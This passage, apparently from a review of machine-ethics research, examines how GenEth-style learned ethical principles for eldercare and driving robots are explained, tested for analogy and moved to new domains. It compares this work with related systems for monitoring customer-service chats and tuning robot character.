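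The map would also show a circle, in which each of three actions is strictly worse than one of the others. No action in the circle can be defended, because the only argument that could defend it against its attacker is one that it attacks. The method would therefore report that no action is justified, while the sorting routine would pick one. Liao and colleagues don't discuss this possibility. Their proof that the justified actions are exactly those the robot may choose assumes that the action at the top of the list is at least as good as every other, which isn't true in a circle.

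The proof also fails in another situation, because the method builds arguments only for actions that satisfy some duty. For example, one action might score 1 on readiness but do severe harm (−2), while the only alternative scores 0 on everything. Clause 7 ranks the neutral action first, so the robot would choose it. But the neutral action gets no argument, so nothing attacks the harmful one, and the method classifies the harmful action as justified. This problem doesn't arise in the situations that Liao and colleagues work through. Building an argument for every action would remove it.

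### How much the explanation reveals

In the warning example, the explanation is faithful to the principle because the clause it cites is one that actually ranks the actions. This is an advantage over human explanations, since a person asked to justify a decision may invent a reason afterwards. Explanations like this can also help people find faults in the principle. Clause 1 would favor getting a patient moving even if doing so caused severe harm, and a nurse who heard that explanation would know at once that the principle needed fixing.

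Still, a faithful explanation can be uninformative. Liao and colleagues cite clause 5 for ranking the warning above notifying the overseer. An action can satisfy that clause without doing better on any duty, so citing it gives the patient no positive reason for the ranking. Clause 3 also applies, and it requires better respect for autonomy, the only duty on which the two actions differ. By the paper's definition, every clause an action satisfies should produce an attack, which would give nine attacks among the four actions instead of the six listed. The extra three don't change the outcome, but one of them contains the explanation the patient would probably want.

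The comparison with charging has a different weakness. It includes the patient's small loss of autonomy from the warning, but a greater loss would not have changed this ranking. Clause 7 allows any loss of autonomy, and it also ranks notifying above charging even though notifying scores −2 on autonomy. A listener might wrongly conclude that the robot weighed a small loss against a larger gain and would have ranked charging higher if the loss had been greater. A better explanation would also include what could have changed the ranking. For example, charging would rank higher if warning protected the patient no better than charging did.

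The robot can say that warning scores 1 on harm, but the method takes this score from the action matrix and cannot trace its origin. Because the decision tree treats all medicines alike, a patient who refuses a vitamin tablet would hear that the warning protects her from harm, and she could reasonably ask what harm. A tree is fairly easy to read, so the robot could list the perceptions that led to the score, and the project's ethicist could attach the example situations behind them. This would at least show her that the type of medicine did not affect the score.

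### When a case is a good analogy

Even if the robot could name the cases behind each clause, those cases might be poor analogies for the current one. Clause 4 of the driving principle requires a speed-limit difference of only 1, but the case behind it has a difference of 4, because the driver was far above the limit. If the car took control from someone who was speeding moderately, it would cite the verdict on a much worse driver, which gives the moderate speeder little reason to accept the decision.

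An analogy is much stronger when the action compares at least as well with its alternative on every duty as the preferred action did in the cited case. If ethicists wanted the car to take control to prevent some harm, they would presumably want it to do so to prevent more harm, other things being equal. For a choice between taking control and leaving the driver in charge, the driving principle gives a definite ranking in 1,070 of the 3,645 possible combinations. In 760 of these (71%), at least one training case supports the favored action in this stronger way.

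This is a fairly good result for six cases, and it suggests that the Andersons' idea of arguing by analogy could often work. But the remaining 310 rankings depend on how the program generalized, and the case cited for them may only loosely resemble the new situation. A robot could run this check before it answers, then say either that ethicists had preferred the same action when there was less reason for it, or that it was extending a rule beyond the cases they had judged. An overseer could use the second answer to identify decisions to review.

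### Whether explanations help people

There seems to be no published user study of explanations from the Andersons' systems. Liao and colleagues expected systems that can argue for their actions to earn more trust. They cited a 1995 study of expert systems, in which Ye and Johnson found justification to be the most effective type of explanation for changing users' attitudes. But users of expert systems receive advice, while the patient is dealing with a robot that has already acted against her wishes. More trust is also not always better, since the patient who refused a vitamin tablet would be right to question the warning.

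Liao and colleagues criticized systems based on deontic logic, the logic of obligation, because a trace of deductive steps "will forever remain opaque" to some people. But their own method produces clause numbers and rows of duty values, which most patients would find just as opaque unless someone translated them into ordinary language. The authors left explanation through dialogue for later work.

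The closest evidence comes from a different kind of system. In *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations*, Krarup, Lindner and colleagues (2022) studied a robot that plans a sequence of actions and checks the plan against one of three principles. The deontological principle forbids any inherently bad action, the utilitarian one requires the best outcome the robot can reach, and the do-no-harm principle forbids causing a bad outcome.

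A user can ask why a plan is permissible or impermissible, and the program identifies the facts responsible. If a plan contains two bad actions, either one alone makes it impermissible under the deontological principle, so the user learns that the robot would have to avoid both. The user can also ask why the robot chose one thing rather than another. The program then makes a new plan that follows the user's suggestion and explains the ethical differences between the two plans. Krarup and colleagues call this a contrastive explanation. In their user study, both types of explanation helped people understand the robot's moral reasoning, and contrastive explanations were more effective in some circumstances.

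This is mildly encouraging for the eldercare robot, because its explanation for warning instead of charging is also contrastive. The explanation for the accepted action is only that nothing attacks it, which would probably be less useful to a patient. But Krarup and colleagues used principles that a person can state in one sentence. Ten learned clauses with thresholds are harder to convey, and people may understand each explanation without knowing what the robot will do next.

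Researchers could test this by showing people the explanation for the warning, then asking what the robot would do if preventing the harm required a much greater loss of autonomy. People who expect the robot to hold back will have understood the explanation but not the clause.

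## Taking the method to a new domain

In 2015, Anderson and Anderson called case-supported principle-based behavior a "domain-independent paradigm". A team that wanted to use it for a hotel robot could keep the format for cases, the learning algorithm and GenEth's interface, since none of them mentions cars or patients. The team would have to supply the rest:

- the robot's ethically significant actions
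- the features that matter in a hotel, with a scale for each
- ethicists who know the domain, and cases on which they agree
- the robot's perceptions, and a way to turn them into duty values

The last item probably takes the most work. The eldercare robot's perceptions include "refused medication", which wouldn't help a robot that carries luggage. With new perceptions, an ethicist would have to fill in new action matrices before a program could learn a new decision tree.

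Other ethical machines have moved between domains in the same way. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* describes an "ethical governor" that Ronald Arkin and colleagues designed to veto unlawful attacks by autonomous weapons. Arkin later adapted it to health care, where it monitors conversations between caregivers and patients with Parkinson's disease. These patients often lose control of their facial muscles, so caregivers miss the cues a face normally gives. The basic architecture stayed the same, with one part gathering evidence and another reasoning about it. But the new governor looks for cues such as raised voices and responds with a remark or a gesture. Its designers had to write new rules for this, and those rules aren't necessarily good just because they fit the existing architecture.

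### How wide the domains are

An ethicist starts a new domain in GenEth by entering a dilemma and its two possible actions, so each domain addresses a single recurring question. The "assisted driving" domain, for example, covers whether the car should take control from its driver, but not how closely it should follow the car in front or whether it should let someone merge.

| Domain | The two actions | Duties | Training cases | Clauses |
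| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Treatment refusal (in MedEthEx) | Try again to change the patient's mind, or accept the refusal | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Medication reminders | Notify the overseer, or do not | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Assisted driving | Take control, or do not | 5 | 6 | 5 |

The four medication reminder cases are the training cases that appeared in the test with five ethicists. The test also included three about search and rescue. The eldercare robot's principle is the largest, with seven duties and ten clauses.

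These examples show that the format can represent dilemmas from several areas. They are weaker evidence for Anderson and Anderson's claim that GenEth can "codify ethical principles in any given domain". The Andersons chose the dilemmas themselves, knowing what the format could express. They also had the project's own ethicist, who took the test and later filled in the robot's matrices. If the features in these domains were well chosen, that may be due more to an experienced ethicist than to the program.

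A fairer trial would give GenEth to two ethicists who have never worked with the Andersons. Each would develop a principle for the same new domain without seeing the other's work, and the researchers would compare the two principles on cases that neither ethicist had entered. If the principles often led to different decisions, GenEth's results would depend heavily on who used it.

### Moving a principle instead of the program

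The 2014 paper does not try out one domain's principle in another. We can do so with treatment refusal and medication reminders, because both use the duties to prevent harm, do good and respect autonomy. Their clauses are remarkably similar:

| Treatment refusal | Medication reminders |
| --- | --- |
| harm ≥ 1 and autonomy ≥ −2 | harm ≥ 1 |
| benefit ≥ 3 and autonomy ≥ −2 | benefit ≥ 3 |
| harm ≥ −1, benefit ≥ −3 and autonomy ≥ −1 | harm ≥ −1, benefit ≥ −3 and autonomy ≥ −1 |
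| autonomy ≥ 3 | No such clause |

In the Andersons' example of a medication reminder, the two actions differ by 2 on autonomy. If that gap never changes, the clause that requires a gap of 3 never applies, the bounds of −2 have no effect, and the two principles give the same answer in every case. A designer could then have used the treatment principle for reminders without collecting any new cases.

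This is encouraging, but the two dilemmas are similar. In both, a patient refuses something and somebody has to decide whether to accept the refusal. The eldercare robot is a harder test, even though it also deals with refused medication. If it used the reminder principle instead of its own ten clauses, it would correctly rank warning the patient and notifying the overseer above the other four actions after a refusal, because only those two prevent harm. But it would rank those two equally, because they differ by 1 on autonomy and the principle's third clause allows a loss of 1. The robot could then notify the overseer without first warning the patient.

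The reminder principle cannot distinguish between these actions because its dilemma included only one way to interfere with the patient, while the robot has a mild way and a stronger one.

A principle also depends on its scales, because a bound of 3 that means "severe" on one scale can be impossible to reach on another. In the robot's published matrices, two actions can't differ by more than 2 on doing good, so the clause that requires a benefit of 3 would never apply. For the same reason, no loss of benefit could violate the third clause, so the robot's other four actions would all tie, although one of them does more good than the rest. Anyone who reuses a principle therefore has to reuse its scales and check whether the new actions differ by steps that the old cases never included.

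### Who else has used GenEth

No one outside the Andersons' group seems to have published a principle derived with GenEth. Yu and colleagues and other reviewers describe the program but don't use it. The group is small, with six people listed on its Machine Ethics website, including the Andersons.

Outside researchers have borrowed the Andersons' reasoning and dilemmas instead. A group at the University of L'Aquila in Italy adopted inductive logic programming (ILP) for much the same reasons the Andersons had, and two researchers in Dublin reused the Andersons' medication dilemma.

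### Rules for a customer-service chat

Many companies have a code of conduct that tells employees to be honest and respect confidentiality. A chatbot cannot apply such general instructions directly, and nobody can specify in advance what they require in every conversation. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2019), in *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming*, proposed learning the more detailed rules from examples. They cite GenEth as earlier work and agree with the Andersons that explicit rules, determined by competent judges or a consensus of ethicists, should guide a machine's behavior.

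Their program classifies one answer at a time as ethical or unethical, whereas GenEth compares two actions. Their program writes its rules in answer set programming (ASP), a logic language that suits rules with exceptions because a rule can depend on something not being known.

A trainer enters customers' questions and the chatbot's answers, and says which answers are unethical. In the worked example, the rules develop like this:

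1. The chatbot calls a product a healthy way to lose weight, with no evidence for the claim. The trainer marks this as unethical, and the program concludes that every answer is unethical.
2. The trainer accepts an answer that has supporting evidence. The program narrows its rule to answers without such evidence.
3. The chatbot tells a customer that they will become fat without the product. This exploits the customer's emotions and spreads a false belief, and the trainer marks it as unethical.
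4. The trainer accepts an answer that exploits emotions without spreading a false belief. The program adds a second rule, that spreading a false belief is unethical.

Like GenEth, the program starts with a rule that is far too broad and narrows it when a case contradicts it. The rule from the first case here prevented the chatbot from saying anything, much as the rule from GenEth's first driving case prevented the car from ever taking control.

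In a new domain, the cases can again fit more than one rule. *Learning Answer Set Programming Rules For Ethical Machines* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2019) considers an employee who promotes a product as environmentally friendly when this has nothing to do with the customer's question. From three unethical answers and two acceptable ones, the program learned that an answer is unethical if it uses an irrelevant sensitive slogan. The rule is sensible, but all three unethical answers were irrelevant and used a sensitive slogan, and neither acceptable answer had either property. "Sensitive slogans are unethical" or "irrelevant answers are unethical" would have fitted the five cases just as well. A trainer could determine which rule is right by adding two cases, one with a relevant sensitive slogan and one with an irrelevant but harmless remark.

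*A Logic-based Multi-agent System for Ethical Monitoring and Evaluation of Dialogues* (Dyoub, Letteri and colleagues, 2021) describes a prototype that uses the method to monitor customer-service chats. One component translates each answer into logical facts, another applies the rules, and a third alerts the employee or chatbot to violations. If no rule covers an answer, a human supervisor labels it and the system learns a new rule.

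ASP also lets the prototype judge an answer on incomplete information and revise the judgment later. When it has no information about whether "environmentally friendly" is relevant, it treats the slogan as irrelevant and judges the answer unethical. If someone then adds that the slogan is relevant, the prototype withdraws its verdict. The drawback is that it flags honest environmental claims as unethical until someone records that they matter to the customer.

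ASP can also describe relations between people, which GenEth's lists of numbers cannot do directly. In one of the group's cases, an employee gives one client's information to another without checking that the second client is authorized to have it. The relevant fact in this case is a relation between the two clients.

A rule that labels a chatbot's answer unethical does not provide an alternative. Such a rule is enough for a monitor that judges single answers, but less suitable for a robot that has to act.

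*Care Robots Learning Rules of Ethical Behavior* (Dyoub, Costantini and Letteri, 2022) illustrates this by applying a learning program from the group's customer-service work to eldercare. A resident named Carla asks a robot, Hal, to take insulin from another resident, Dave. Hal consults a human teacher and learns that taking someone's insulin is unethical unless Hal knows that the person is not diabetic. To adapt the program, the researchers supplied new facts, six labeled examples and a new teacher.

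The rule is sensibly cautious about Dave, but it ignores everything else. Its verdict is the same whether Carla is in danger or merely wants a spare dose, and if Dave is not diabetic, it permits taking his insulin without asking. With GenEth, an ethicist would at least have to score both taking the insulin and leaving it, and Carla's danger would count against leaving it. The ethicist would still have to remember to consider Dave's consent.

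Dyoub and her colleagues acknowledge that this work is at an early stage. As of 2021, they had tested their prototype on only a very small set of examples and had set up a website to collect more. Even with ILP, a person still had to write the declarations that specify which facts a rule may use, which is equivalent to choosing GenEth's features.

### Tuning a robot to its setting

Moving a robot to a new place can be as difficult as moving it to a new kind of work. Ramanayake and Nallur (2024), in *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*, point out that people's expectations of the same robot differ between regions, and even within one region. They think it may be wrong to impose a majority's values on a group with a distinct culture. But writing separate rules for each place takes a lot of work. They cite an estimate that adapting a driverless car to one locality would take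 nearly 200 rules.

Their alternative is to give a robot a character that its owners can adjust. They tested this in a simulation of the medication dilemma, which they credit to Anderson and colleagues. A resident acknowledges a reminder but does not take the medicine. The robot can remind the resident again, record the missed dose, or alert a care worker. Under a built-in rule, it should alert the care worker.

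The robot may break this rule if past cases and its character both support doing so. An eldercare practitioner with more than ten years of experience provided the cases, judging which actions were acceptable and why. The robot looks up the three most similar cases. Its character consists of three settings: the weight it gives to autonomy, the weight it gives to the resident's well-being, and how much risk it will take.

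To break a rule for the sake of a value, an action must score at least (10 − C)/10 on that value, where C is the robot's setting for it. Recording a missed dose scores 0.5 on autonomy, so a robot may do this only if its autonomy setting is at least 5. The action must also score at least (C − 10)/10 on the other value, where C is now the setting for that other value. A robot with a well-being setting of 8 therefore rejects any action that scores below −0.2 on well-being. The risk must also stay under a limit that rises with the third setting.

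The researchers compared four characters in six situations. When the medicine was a painkiller and the resident had missed no earlier doses, character made a clear difference:

- A robot that valued autonomy and accepted risk followed up twice, then recorded the missed dose.
- One that valued well-being and accepted risk followed up once, then alerted the care worker.
- One that valued autonomy but avoided risk kept reminding the resident until the simulation ended.

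When the medicine was insulin, all four robots alerted the care worker as soon as the resident failed to take it after acknowledging the reminder. The practitioner's cases agreed with the rule in this situation, so none of the robots' characters could override it.

Two ethicists rated the robots' behavior from 1 to 5. Their 48 ratings average about 4.1, and the only one below 3 went to a robot that kept asking the resident to take a painkiller. But the ethicists were supposed to take each robot's character into account. One of them explained two middling ratings by saying that robots that gave autonomy so much weight should have overridden the expert. The ratings therefore partly measure whether a robot stayed in character. They don't show that residents of any particular care home would want that character, and no care home helped choose the characters.

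GenEth can instead be adapted to a place by asking local ethicists to judge the existing cases again. The features and scales could often stay the same, so this should take less work than entering a new domain. For example, suppose ethicists in one town think a robot should respect a refusal even when the patient will lose a large benefit. Entering that verdict would force GenEth to tighten the clause that lets a benefit of 3 outweigh autonomy. There would be a record of who wanted the change and in which case.

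A character setting is quicker to change, but it affects many situations at once. Ramanayake and Nallur acknowledge that no combination of their settings would make a robot alert the care worker immediately about a painkiller but only record a missed dose of blood pressure medicine. GenEth could not learn this behavior from the harm scores either. A clause that accepts an alert to prevent a small harm also accepts one to prevent a larger harm, if nothing else differs. The ethicists would have to name another feature to explain their verdicts, such as the pain a resident suffers without the painkiller. If they could not think of one, they would have good reason to reconsider the verdicts.

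### Handing the work to a language model

Language models are good at much of the work still done by hand. The 2021 chat monitor could translate only simple sentences into logical facts, but a current model could handle ordinary conversation. It could also suggest features that nobody has entered yet, which GenEth's help system cannot do. From a description of the driving dilemma, for example, it could suggest accounting for a cyclist in the next lane.

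A more ambitious approach is to skip the numbers, show the model pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and ask it to write a principle that explains the choices. This fits the Andersons' idea of a case, since each pair contains two options and a verdict. The model might write something like "Respect the patient's refusal unless it would lead to serious harm." Most people would find that easier to read than a list of bounds, but somebody has to decide what counts as serious each time. A second model might apply the principle differently from the first, even to the cases used to write it. A short program can check GenEth's clauses against every training case and always get the same answer.

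The two methods could work together. A language model could propose the features and score the actions without seeing the verdicts. Ethicists would correct both, and ILP would learn the clauses. The ethicists would still have to judge the cases themselves, because a model's prediction of their verdicts cannot show that they agree.
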